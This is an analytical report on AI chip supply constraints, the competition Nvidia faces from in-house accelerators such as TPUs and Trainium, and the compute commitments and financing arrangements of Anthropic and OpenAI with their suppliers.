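Suppose the packaging lines can complete a million accelerators a year, all of them Nvidia's, and each provides one unit of computing. A new designer then takes 200,000 of Nvidia's places on those lines for chips that are 80% as fast. Each year's output is now 800,000 units from Nvidia and 160,000 from the newcomer, or 4% less computing than before. If the newcomer's chips were 20% faster than Nvidia's, the output would be 4% more than before.

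If the newcomer takes a share s of the slots and its chips have r times the performance of the chips they displace, total computing changes by a fraction s × (r − 1). Even an impressive design has a modest effect on the total until it takes a large share of the slots.

The example treats all packages alike, but a larger package takes up more of a wafer on the packaging line. When memory is the bottleneck, performance per gigabyte of HBM matters more than performance per chip. A chip that is 80% as fast as Nvidia's but uses half the memory would provide 1.6 times as much computing power from the same supply of HBM. It would raise the world's total computing power if someone could make and package twice as many chips.

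Designers are already trying to make the memory supply go further. SK Hynix says some customers want HBM in shorter stacks, and its supply plans allow for a change from 12 layers to 8 in the next generation.

The newcomer also lowers prices less than its costs would allow. Suppose every chip costs $10,000 to make and Nvidia charges $40,000, the price at which buyers want all of the million chips available and no more. The newcomer's chips are just as good, and it would accept a 60% margin, so it could sell them for $25,000 each. But it has only 200,000 chips, and could sell all of them for about $40,000 each.

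If a designer charges $25,000 for a chip that could sell for $40,000, its customers save $15,000 a chip and everyone else still pays $40,000. Those customers could sell computing time on the chips at the market rate and keep the savings, as Google and Amazon can with their in-house chips. The market price falls only if factories make more chips or buyers want fewer.

### Who keeps the money

The companies that make the scarce parts can also take some of the designer's profit by charging more. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging accounted for 15% and the processor for only 13%.

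With that split, memory would account for $6,300 of the $10,000 it costs to make the chip in the example. If the price of memory doubled, the chip would cost $16,300 to make, and Nvidia's margin at a price of $40,000 would fall from 75% to 59%. The extra $6,300 would go to the memory maker, and buyers would pay the same price.

Judging by SK Hynix's accounts, a lot of money already seems to be moving in this direction. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $62 billion, or 80% of its revenue, up from 47% a year earlier. Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter was 67% of revenue. SK Hynix also sells ordinary memory for servers and phones, so not all of its profit came from HBM. Its shipments of DRAM, which includes HBM, rose about 10% from the previous quarter, and its average DRAM price rose more than 25%.

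TSMC is also reportedly considering price increases for 2027 of up to 20% for CoWoS packaging and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers, though it hasn't confirmed either. At 2025 cost shares, a 20% rise in packaging prices would add 3% to a chip's component costs, while the same rise in memory prices would add almost 13%. Customers who want more capacity than TSMC first allotted them might have to pay a premium that raises some costs by as much as 25%, which would mostly hurt designers trying to grow quickly.

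### What happened to prices in 2026

Nvidia's rivals had better chips and more customers in 2026 than ever before, yet computing became more expensive. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Epoch AI thought the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI, which were buying computing faster than the world was adding it.

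SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found an even larger rise over a slightly different period. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. An old chip should get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so a rise of almost 40% is strong evidence of a shortage. GPUs for rent without a long contract were sold out and existing customers were keeping theirs, so developers who hadn't signed contracts early had few options, however much they were willing to pay.

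The price increase of more than 15% on Nvidia's servers applies to systems that ship from early 2027. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a post for the computing marketplace Akash, notes that Bloomberg and The Information both attributed the increase to rising memory costs. Nvidia is absorbing the extra cost on existing orders to honour the agreed prices, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

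Memory is a plausible reason for the price increase, but may not be the only one. For a company with a 75% margin, a 15% price increase covers a 60% rise in costs. If Nvidia's costs rise by less than that, it will earn more on each server than before. Its rivals have too few spare chips to undercut it.

Competition may still have had some effect. Prices might have risen further if Google and Amazon had given up on their own chips. But if TSMC had then used the same wafers and packaging lines for Nvidia GPUs, the difference would probably have been small.

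SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*. The company benefits when customers believe this, because worried customers sign long contracts. Still, customers do seem to believe it, since they are paying deposits, and Micron said in September that it had contracts for more than 75% of the next year's output.

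SK Hynix's building plans are more cautious than its forecast. It will build the shells of new factories ahead of schedule, but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Memory makers have often built too much in a boom and lost money afterwards. If they all hold back this time, the shortage could last longer than it would if the only obstacle were the technical difficulty of building factories.

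### How rivals could add capacity

Manufacturing capacity doesn't stay fixed for long, which weakens the argument that more designers wouldn't mean more chips. Stephen Innes, managing partner of the investment firm SPI Asset Management, expects memory makers' extraordinary profits to draw in enough new capacity to eventually weaken prices, according to Asianet Newsable's *SKHY Stock Jumps Premarket*. He thinks the long-term contracts will soften the industry's next downturn but not prevent it.

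Rival designers could speed this up by paying for factories or giving new suppliers their first large orders. AMD has announced investments of more than $10 billion in Taiwan's chip industry, including packaging partnerships, according to The Standard's *AI boom turns chip packaging into the next battleground for semiconductors*. Broadcom plans a joint venture in Singapore with the Taiwanese company Powertech, which packages chips on large rectangular panels to waste less material. Powertech will invest $400 million, and production could begin in 2028.

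Intel may be the best example of Nvidia's rivals adding packaging capacity that Nvidia alone would not have. Its packaging process, EMIB, connects chips with small silicon bridges inside the board instead of a full layer of silicon beneath them. According to udn, Amazon expects to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google for its TPU v9 a year later. Taiwanese analysts think the newer version of EMIB could provide the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2028, about a sixth of what TSMC is expected to have by the end of that year. These orders give Intel a reason to expand and free space at TSMC.

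AMD and Nvidia are also freeing up space at TSMC by sending some of their server processors to other packaging companies. DIGITIMES expects demand for CoWoS-like packaging at two of them, ASE and Amkor, to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 figure.

Extra packaging doesn't help much without memory to put in the packages. In March 2026, Samsung agreed to work with AMD on next-generation AI memory, according to Hindustan Times. The agreement will increase the world's memory supply if it leads Samsung to build production lines it would not have built for Nvidia. If it only reserves part of Samsung's existing output for AMD, other designers will get less.

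Chips that don't use HBM avoid the memory shortage. Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor the size of a dinner plate that stores data in its own memory. The chip needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, though it still needs wafers from TSMC. If many customers could use such chips, the total supply of computing would grow even while HBM was scarce. Cerebras accounts for only about 2% of the computing agreements that J.P. Morgan's Michael Cembalest counted, so the effect is small for now.

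Most of the new packaging capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028, and new memory factories may take longer. The first chips made with this added capacity will mostly go to the companies that paid for the expansion or signed contracts early. Smaller developers would benefit later, if supply overtakes demand and owners of computing capacity have to look for customers again.

Something like this happened after the shortage of 2023. Contract prices for GPUs fell from $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of that year to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Part of the fall reflects the age of the chips, but the supply of computing was also growing quickly. Prices fell this much even though Nvidia still dominated the market.

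## Who owns and who uses the chips that compete with Nvidia's?

While chips are scarce, developers depend on the companies that already have them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest owners of data centres (often called hyperscalers), held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon also design the main in-house chips. If most of the chips that compete with Nvidia's go to companies that already had a lot of computing power, competition between chip designers may not add much competition between developers.

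### The owners

Google had the largest fleet of AI chips at the end of 2025, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. TPUs made up 3.7 million of that and Nvidia GPUs the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of which were AMD GPUs. These counts leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but Epoch AI notes that both make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

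Nvidia's share of the world's stock of AI chips shrank over the same period. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about two thirds of the stock, or a little over 13 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Google's TPU fleet quadrupled that year, while the world's stock tripled.

The correlation between these two trends doesn't prove that Nvidia's rivals make ownership more concentrated. Epoch AI's data also omits Google's TPUs from before 2023. Those chips would have made up more of the small total in early 2024 than of the much larger total in late 2025, so the five companies' real starting share was probably above 63%, and the real increase smaller.

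The hyperscalers would still own most AI chips if they had never designed any. Excluding TPUs and Trainium2, the five companies hold about 9.6 million of the world's roughly 15.4 million H100-equivalents, or 62%. Their share would probably have been higher, because they would have spent some of the money for their own chips on Nvidia GPUs instead.

In-house chips let Google and Amazon get more computing for the same money. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on a TPU v7 costs its owner 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar rated speed, so a fixed budget buys about 1.8 times as many hours on the TPU.

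### The users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Google and Meta own huge fleets but need many of their chips to choose advertisements and posts, and Google rents many to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five frontier developers had for their own research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
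|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The first two intervals overlap so much that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may well have had more computing than OpenAI.

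Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI disclosed, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. For DeepMind, Epoch AI multiplies Google's fleet by the share that was running (69%) and then by the share of those chips that DeepMind used (46%, but it could be anywhere from 32% to 67%).

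The table includes chips that serve customers, so it doesn't rank developers by what they can train. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If Anthropic had already divided its computing that way in December 2025, it would have had about 0.8 million H100-equivalents for research, close to OpenAI's 0.87 million.

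Only two of the five, DeepMind and Anthropic, relied heavily on in-house chips. DeepMind mainly uses TPUs. Anthropic rented TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about half of its electrical capacity. That would mean Anthropic used about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity, making it by far the chip's largest outside user at the end of 2025.

### The computing that frontier developers don't use

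The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Vendors had sold around 20 million, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used about half, although the estimates for Google and Meta would then be lower too. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's capacity. Smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models and recommendation systems probably used much of the rest.

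OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding into what seems to be plenty of room for newcomers. They used 15% to 20% of the running capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. If the two companies start at 20% and both grow at OpenAI's rate while the world's computing keeps tripling each year, they will have 40% after two and a half years and just over 80% after five.

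In this scenario, the rest of the world's computing would still grow every year. In the first year it grows 2.75-fold, while the two leaders' computing grows fourfold. By the fifth year, the rest of the world's computing grows only 1.3-fold.

The leaders could not continue like this for long, because they would run out of other people's chips to take over. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require spending on data centres and chips to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It expects frontier developers to slow down, take over most of the industry's computing, or both. A slowdown would make the leaders easier to catch, but that would not help a follower they had outbid for the chips it needs.

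Some computing capacity has already moved from a smaller developer to a larger one. In 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of its two big data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of the computing capacity SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is expanding the other site, so it is still competing with Anthropic.

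### How an outsider can get an in-house chip

Most outsiders who use in-house chips rent them in the designer's own data centres. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Alphabet's finance chief said Google's cloud business used around half of the company's machine-learning computing in 2025, and forecast slightly more than half for 2026. Part of the cloud business's share runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that about a third of Google's running chips, or 1.1 million H100-equivalents, were left for other cloud uses, including rental to outside developers. That figure includes Nvidia GPUs as well as TPUs.

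Renting suits a small developer, which can start with a few chips and doesn't need a building to house them. But the chips' owner decides how much capacity to offer and what to charge when the contract comes up for renewal.

A developer can also lease machines and put them in a data centre that the chip's designer doesn't run. Anthropic is moving from using only the cloud to dedicated data centres and directly leased chips, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It leases equipment from Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, and neither side can cancel the lease except in a default. Broadcom also helps fund the lease payments through $42 billion of notes, whose 9% interest accumulates rather than being due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Leasing guarantees Anthropic a supply of chips, but it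 has to keep paying even if it no longer needs them.

Google has also begun to sell TPUs outright, though it still kept most of them for itself in July 2026, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Reuters reported in *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* that by October the sales were making a "meaningful" contribution to Google Cloud's revenue, and that Google expected them to rise significantly in 2027. Alphabet doesn't publish the amount. Customers buy a complete system with storage, networking and compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the chip, according to Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026). They still need a site, electricity and people to run it, so buying is mainly an option for large developers and cloud companies.

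Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian said in September that its TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler competitor's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). He presumably meant Amazon, which makes the Trainium chip. Trainium's largest outside user, Anthropic, runs it in Amazon's data centres. If Amazon sold complete Trainium racks, other cloud companies could host them and developers could use the chip without renting it from Amazon.

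### When the supplier is also a rival

Google, Amazon and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models, but they also develop competing models. In its prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It warns that they can see some of its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. In an earlier draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic said that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own and that its business could suffer if its outside computing were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

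Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Google or Amazon has ever held chips back. But Anthropic does depend on them. Sales through the three companies' clouds brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and it says that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

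Whether Google would gain by holding back chips depends on where Anthropic's customers would go. In a hypothetical case, a business pays $100 for Anthropic's model, Claude, through Google's cloud. Google keeps a fee of $25, and Anthropic spends $40 on renting TPUs that cost Google $20 to provide, so Google makes $45 in total. If the business bought Gemini for $100 instead, and Gemini needed the same chips, Google would make $80. Google would therefore gain from driving Anthropic's customers away only if more than 56% of their spending went to Gemini rather than to OpenAI or someone else.

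This assumes that Google wouldn't have built the chips without Anthropic as a customer. In a shortage, Google could easily rent them to another developer, and would make $20 even when the business went to OpenAI. The threshold then falls to 42%, so a supplier has more reason to squeeze a rival when chips are scarce. The prices are invented, but the fee is within the 20% to 40% that Epoch AI infers cloud companies kept from sales of Anthropic's models in 2025.

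Google's investment in Anthropic hardly changes the calculation. Hindustan Times puts Google's economic stake at 6.6% or more, so its share of the $35 that Anthropic has left would be about $2. In this example, Google earns far more from Anthropic as its supplier and reseller than as its shareholder.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Google and Amazon hold shares without normal voting rights, so neither can vote to change Anthropic's plans. Their agreements also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each company can waive its own cap. Google has some influence through its funding, because it can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets. Those targets push Anthropic to grow, which Google would be unlikely to want if it were trying to weaken a competitor.

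Long contracts make it difficult for a supplier to cut off a customer suddenly, but the supplier has more room to favour its own researchers when a contract ends or a new generation of chips arrives. Outsiders might not notice if it did. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships. Only four of them, none with Google, are named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings.

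### Why suppliers sell to rivals anyway

Google and Amazon have good commercial reasons to supply their competitors. The cost of designing a chip doesn't depend much on how many the company makes, so outside customers help pay for the next design. Larger orders also help a designer secure scarce memory and packaging. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because of TPU systems.

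Jeremy Saltzberg, an investment officer at Check Capital, told Reuters he had no reason to think margins on TPUs would differ significantly from those on Nvidia's GPUs. If he is right, Google has a strong incentive to sell, but its customers won't save much compared with buying from Nvidia.

Selling hardware also uses cash, because Google has to pay for TPU systems well before its customers do. Alphabet reported another quarter of cash burn in October 2026 while planning a sharp rise in spending on its own AI infrastructure. It may therefore prefer customers who commit to large orders in advance.

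Amazon has an even stronger reason than Google to treat Anthropic well, because it would struggle to replace a customer that uses more than half of its Trainium2 capacity. This mutual dependence could become a problem if demand for AI disappoints. The International Monetary Fund worries that such intertwined investments could cause share prices to fall, debts to become harder to repay and revenue to fall short all at once, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A bad year for Anthropic would reduce the value of Amazon's investment and leave Amazon with fewer orders to justify the next Trainium chip.

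A newcomer has no comparable bargaining power, since losing its business would barely affect Amazon or Google. The newcomer might benefit more if Google sold TPUs to independent cloud companies, because it could then rent them from a supplier that doesn't train competing models.

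## What do Anthropic's and OpenAI's deals with several chip suppliers show?

Anthropic and OpenAI can bargain with chip suppliers in ways that a newcomer can't. Each has signed agreements with most of the companies that sell or rent out accelerators on a large scale. The terms give some idea of how much a buyer gains from competition between those companies and what it has to promise in return.

### How Anthropic added suppliers

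Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, and the Trainium chips at Project Rainier train and run Anthropic's models.

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. It valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. A month later it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud and to take up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

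The April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom was larger, though accounts of its size differ. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, while InterCapital puts it at about 3.5 gigawatts, arriving from 2027 to 2031. Both also list up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon.

Anthropic then turned again to Nvidia GPUs. Between May and October it signed a series of deals with SpaceXAI, whose maximum total cost rose from $45 billion to $84.5 billion and then to $120.5 billion. In August it agreed to spend up to $44.6 billion on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from Nscale, a British data-centre company. It also expects to spend more than $20 billion on computing from AMD.

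Anthropic has bought whatever computing power it could get rather than using its other suppliers to leave Nvidia. One would expect this from a company whose sales are limited by a shortage of computing power.

### Which chips train Claude

Anthropic has said little about which chips train its Claude models. In an October 2025 statement, it called Amazon its "primary training partner", so of the four kinds of chip it uses, Trainium has the best-documented role in training. In the same statement, it linked the extra TPUs to customer demand, testing, alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) and keeping its models at the frontier. According to tportal, the Azure capacity is for both scaling and training Claude.

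None of this links a named model to a particular chip or describes a single training run spread over several kinds of chip. Anthropic says in the prospectus for its share sale that it manages its computing "as a single, fungible pool", according to Mint, with software that sends each job to the chips where it is most productive. That doesn't require any run to span several kinds of chip, since the software could put pretraining on Trainium, generate attempts for reinforcement learning on TPUs and answer customers on GPUs.

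In a document meant to sell shares, Anthropic presents this flexibility as an advantage that "took years and significant investment to build". The published results don't show whether it is one. Anthropic earned about $2 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, but that ratio also depends on its prices and on how much research it does.

Analysts whom Mint quotes find the claim plausible within limits. Patrick Moorhead, head of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, thinks a customer able to move between four platforms can bargain harder over Nvidia's prices. But he says that moving is difficult, particularly for training, and that only the biggest AI companies can afford it.

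The shortage affected Anthropic even though it could use four kinds of chip. Anthropic normally books computing 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the quarter's loss to purchases of short-term compute. Those purchases did add to the loss, but the accounts also include a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

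### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Several totals for Anthropic's computing commitments are in circulation, and they count different things:

| Total | Origin | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft prospectus, reported in September 2026 | Expected spending with six suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | Public prospectus of 26 October | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion for later capacity |
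| About $800 billion | Journalists' sums, late October | Individual contracts and plans, including some that Anthropic can cancel |
| $895.4 billion | Amended prospectus of 2 November | Purchase and lease commitments through 2045 |

The amounts that Reuters reported add up to the first total. Broadcom's leases come to $161.2 billion, Google's contract to $111.1 billion, Amazon's to $110 billion and Microsoft's to $31.4 billion. SpaceXAI's $84.5 billion and AMD's $20 billion bring the sum to $518.2 billion. According to the draft, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of these commitments or would have to pay for them regardless of use. The first four contracts make up about the same share of the total.

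The second total comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). It includes $125–150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

Downing puts Anthropic's TPU and GPU contracts at about $800 billion. The financial news site MarketWatch calculated a total of up to $807 billion, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating as a fixed liability. The published amounts for individual suppliers add up to $807 billion if they include $150 billion for the later Google chips and $20 billion for AMD, so MarketWatch probably included both.

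The amended prospectus gives the best total for Anthropic's formal commitments, $895.4 billion. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that one side may end. The remaining 76% or so is firm. The total excludes the later Google chips and the AMD purchase because those deals don't have fixed dollar commitments. Including them would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

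The total had reached about $900.9 billion by the time Anthropic priced its shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). The October filing described the $120.5 billion SpaceXAI arrangement separately and gave no overall total, so the increase from $417 billion in late October doesn't mean that Anthropic signed nearly half a trillion dollars of deals in a few weeks.

These are the largest suppliers that the filings name:

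| Supplier | Main chips | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | about $161bn | Only after a default |
| Google | TPUs | at least $121.3bn | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | up to $120.5bn | Yes, with 90 days' notice from March |
| Amazon | Trainium | at least $110bn | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | at least $44.9bn | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
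| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | up to $44.6bn | Yes, for any part that arrives too late |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | $41.3bn | Not reported |

Suppliers of Nvidia computing account for up to $251 billion of this, or 39%. The split is rough because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia GPUs. But it suggests that most of Anthropic's planned spending goes to chips that compete with Nvidia's, and that the Nvidia contracts are easier to leave. If demand fell, Anthropic would have reason to drop SpaceXAI's GPUs first, even if they were the better chips, because it would have to pay for the TPUs and Trainium anyway.

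Only $69.8 billion of the total is due in the year after 30 September 2026, and about half is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, which would almost cover the first year's payments if Anthropic spent it on nothing else.

### Contracts and working chips

Much of what Anthropic has promised to pay for doesn't exist yet. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. In the first half of the year, the company spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. Other companies have to raise the money, build the sites and install the chips.

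Nscale may struggle to do this. It expects the first building of its West Virginia campus to cost $10–10.5 billion and the computing equipment another $21–22 billion, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. Its 2025 revenue was $33 million. As of November 2026, it had ordered some of the equipment but had no binding commitments for the financing that its agreements with Anthropic require. Across all its sites and customers, 50,000 of about 461,000 planned accelerators were running, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026).

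Nscale ordered early because waiting was also risky. Its contract excuses some delays caused by an industry-wide GPU shortage, but only if it placed firm orders in time. A small cloud company can therefore enter the market by relying on Anthropic's promise to pay, but it carries much of the risk that the chips or the money arrive late.

### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI added suppliers quickly in 2025. It started renting TPUs from Google, then announced agreements for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). In October it also announced 10 gigawatts of accelerators that it would design itself and develop with Broadcom.

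The three agreements measured in gigawatts total 26 gigawatts, nearly 14 times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At $50 billion a gigawatt, building it all would cost $1.3 trillion. This capacity is planned over several years rather than already in use. The Broadcom rollout, for example, was due to begin in the second half of 2026 and run through 2029, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*.

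An AI developer can add a cloud supplier without adding a chip supplier. OpenAI's $38 billion agreement with Amazon in November 2025 was for Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's data centres. OpenAI didn't agree to use Amazon's own Trainium chips until February 2026, when it committed to about 2 gigawatts of capacity as part of a larger deal in which Amazon also invested in the company. In January 2026 it had agreed to take 750 megawatts of systems from Cerebras, whose large chips produce answers very quickly.

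OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs is less certain than these other deals. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported it in October 2026, citing one unnamed person. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026) carries a similar Bloomberg account from a person familiar with the matter, who said the final terms were still unknown. OpenAI and Google declined to comment. OpenAI was already renting TPUs and had an agreement with AMD, which TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026) overlooks when it calls the plan the company's first move away from depending solely on Nvidia.

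OpenAI relies heavily on Nvidia GPUs for both training and inference. It is known to use other chips mostly for inference. It rented TPUs to support its products, and its own chip runs trained models. Anthropic's case is therefore better evidence that a developer can train at the frontier without depending on Nvidia. OpenAI can still free Nvidia GPUs for training by moving customers' requests to other chips.

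### How suppliers finance their customers

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Chip designers and cloud companies now help cover such shortfalls by investing in their customers, lending to them or guaranteeing their debts.

AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI receives the rights in stages, as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. If AMD charged $35 billion a gigawatt, which Nvidia says is its own price, OpenAI would in effect get 46% of its money back. AMD's other shareholders would bear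 the cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company.

AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, and Anthropic expects to buy more than $20 billion of computing from AMD.

Broadcom's $42 billion of notes let Anthropic postpone part of its lease payments. At 9% annual interest, compounded quarterly, $1 billion of postponed payments would grow to $1.56 billion in five years.

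If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the same debt grows to $1.90 billion. Broadcom could then convert the notes into Anthropic shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Broadcom would get $1,000 worth of shares for each $850 of debt. The financing therefore becomes more expensive when weak revenue makes it harder for Anthropic to pay.

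Broadcom is also guaranteeing a separate $63 billion arrangement, announced in October 2026. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company, which will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion so that the lenders recovered $29 billion, and they would lose the other $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum loss is about $43 billion.

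Andrew Giudici of the credit-rating agency KBRA says lenders need more protection for TPUs than for Nvidia GPUs because fewer companies can use TPUs, so a repossessed TPU is harder to lease again. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer such guarantees to compete with Nvidia, which also supports the financing of some large customers.

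Chip suppliers are therefore competing on credit as well as on price and speed, though mostly for their largest customers.

The cloud companies attach their own conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion portions, releasing each one when Anthropic reaches a target for computing capacity. When Anthropic made its $30 billion commitment to Azure, Nvidia planned to invest up to $10 billion in the company and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

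Nvidia's plan for OpenAI was much larger. Nvidia would pay up to $100 billion, in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt. The plan never became a binding contract, and in February 2026 Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round.

Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's money comes back as sales. That isn't a problem if the developer's customers eventually pay for the computing. The suppliers have also done very well on paper. At the price of Anthropic's share sale, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google's about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). But Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says guarantees like Broadcom's may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system.

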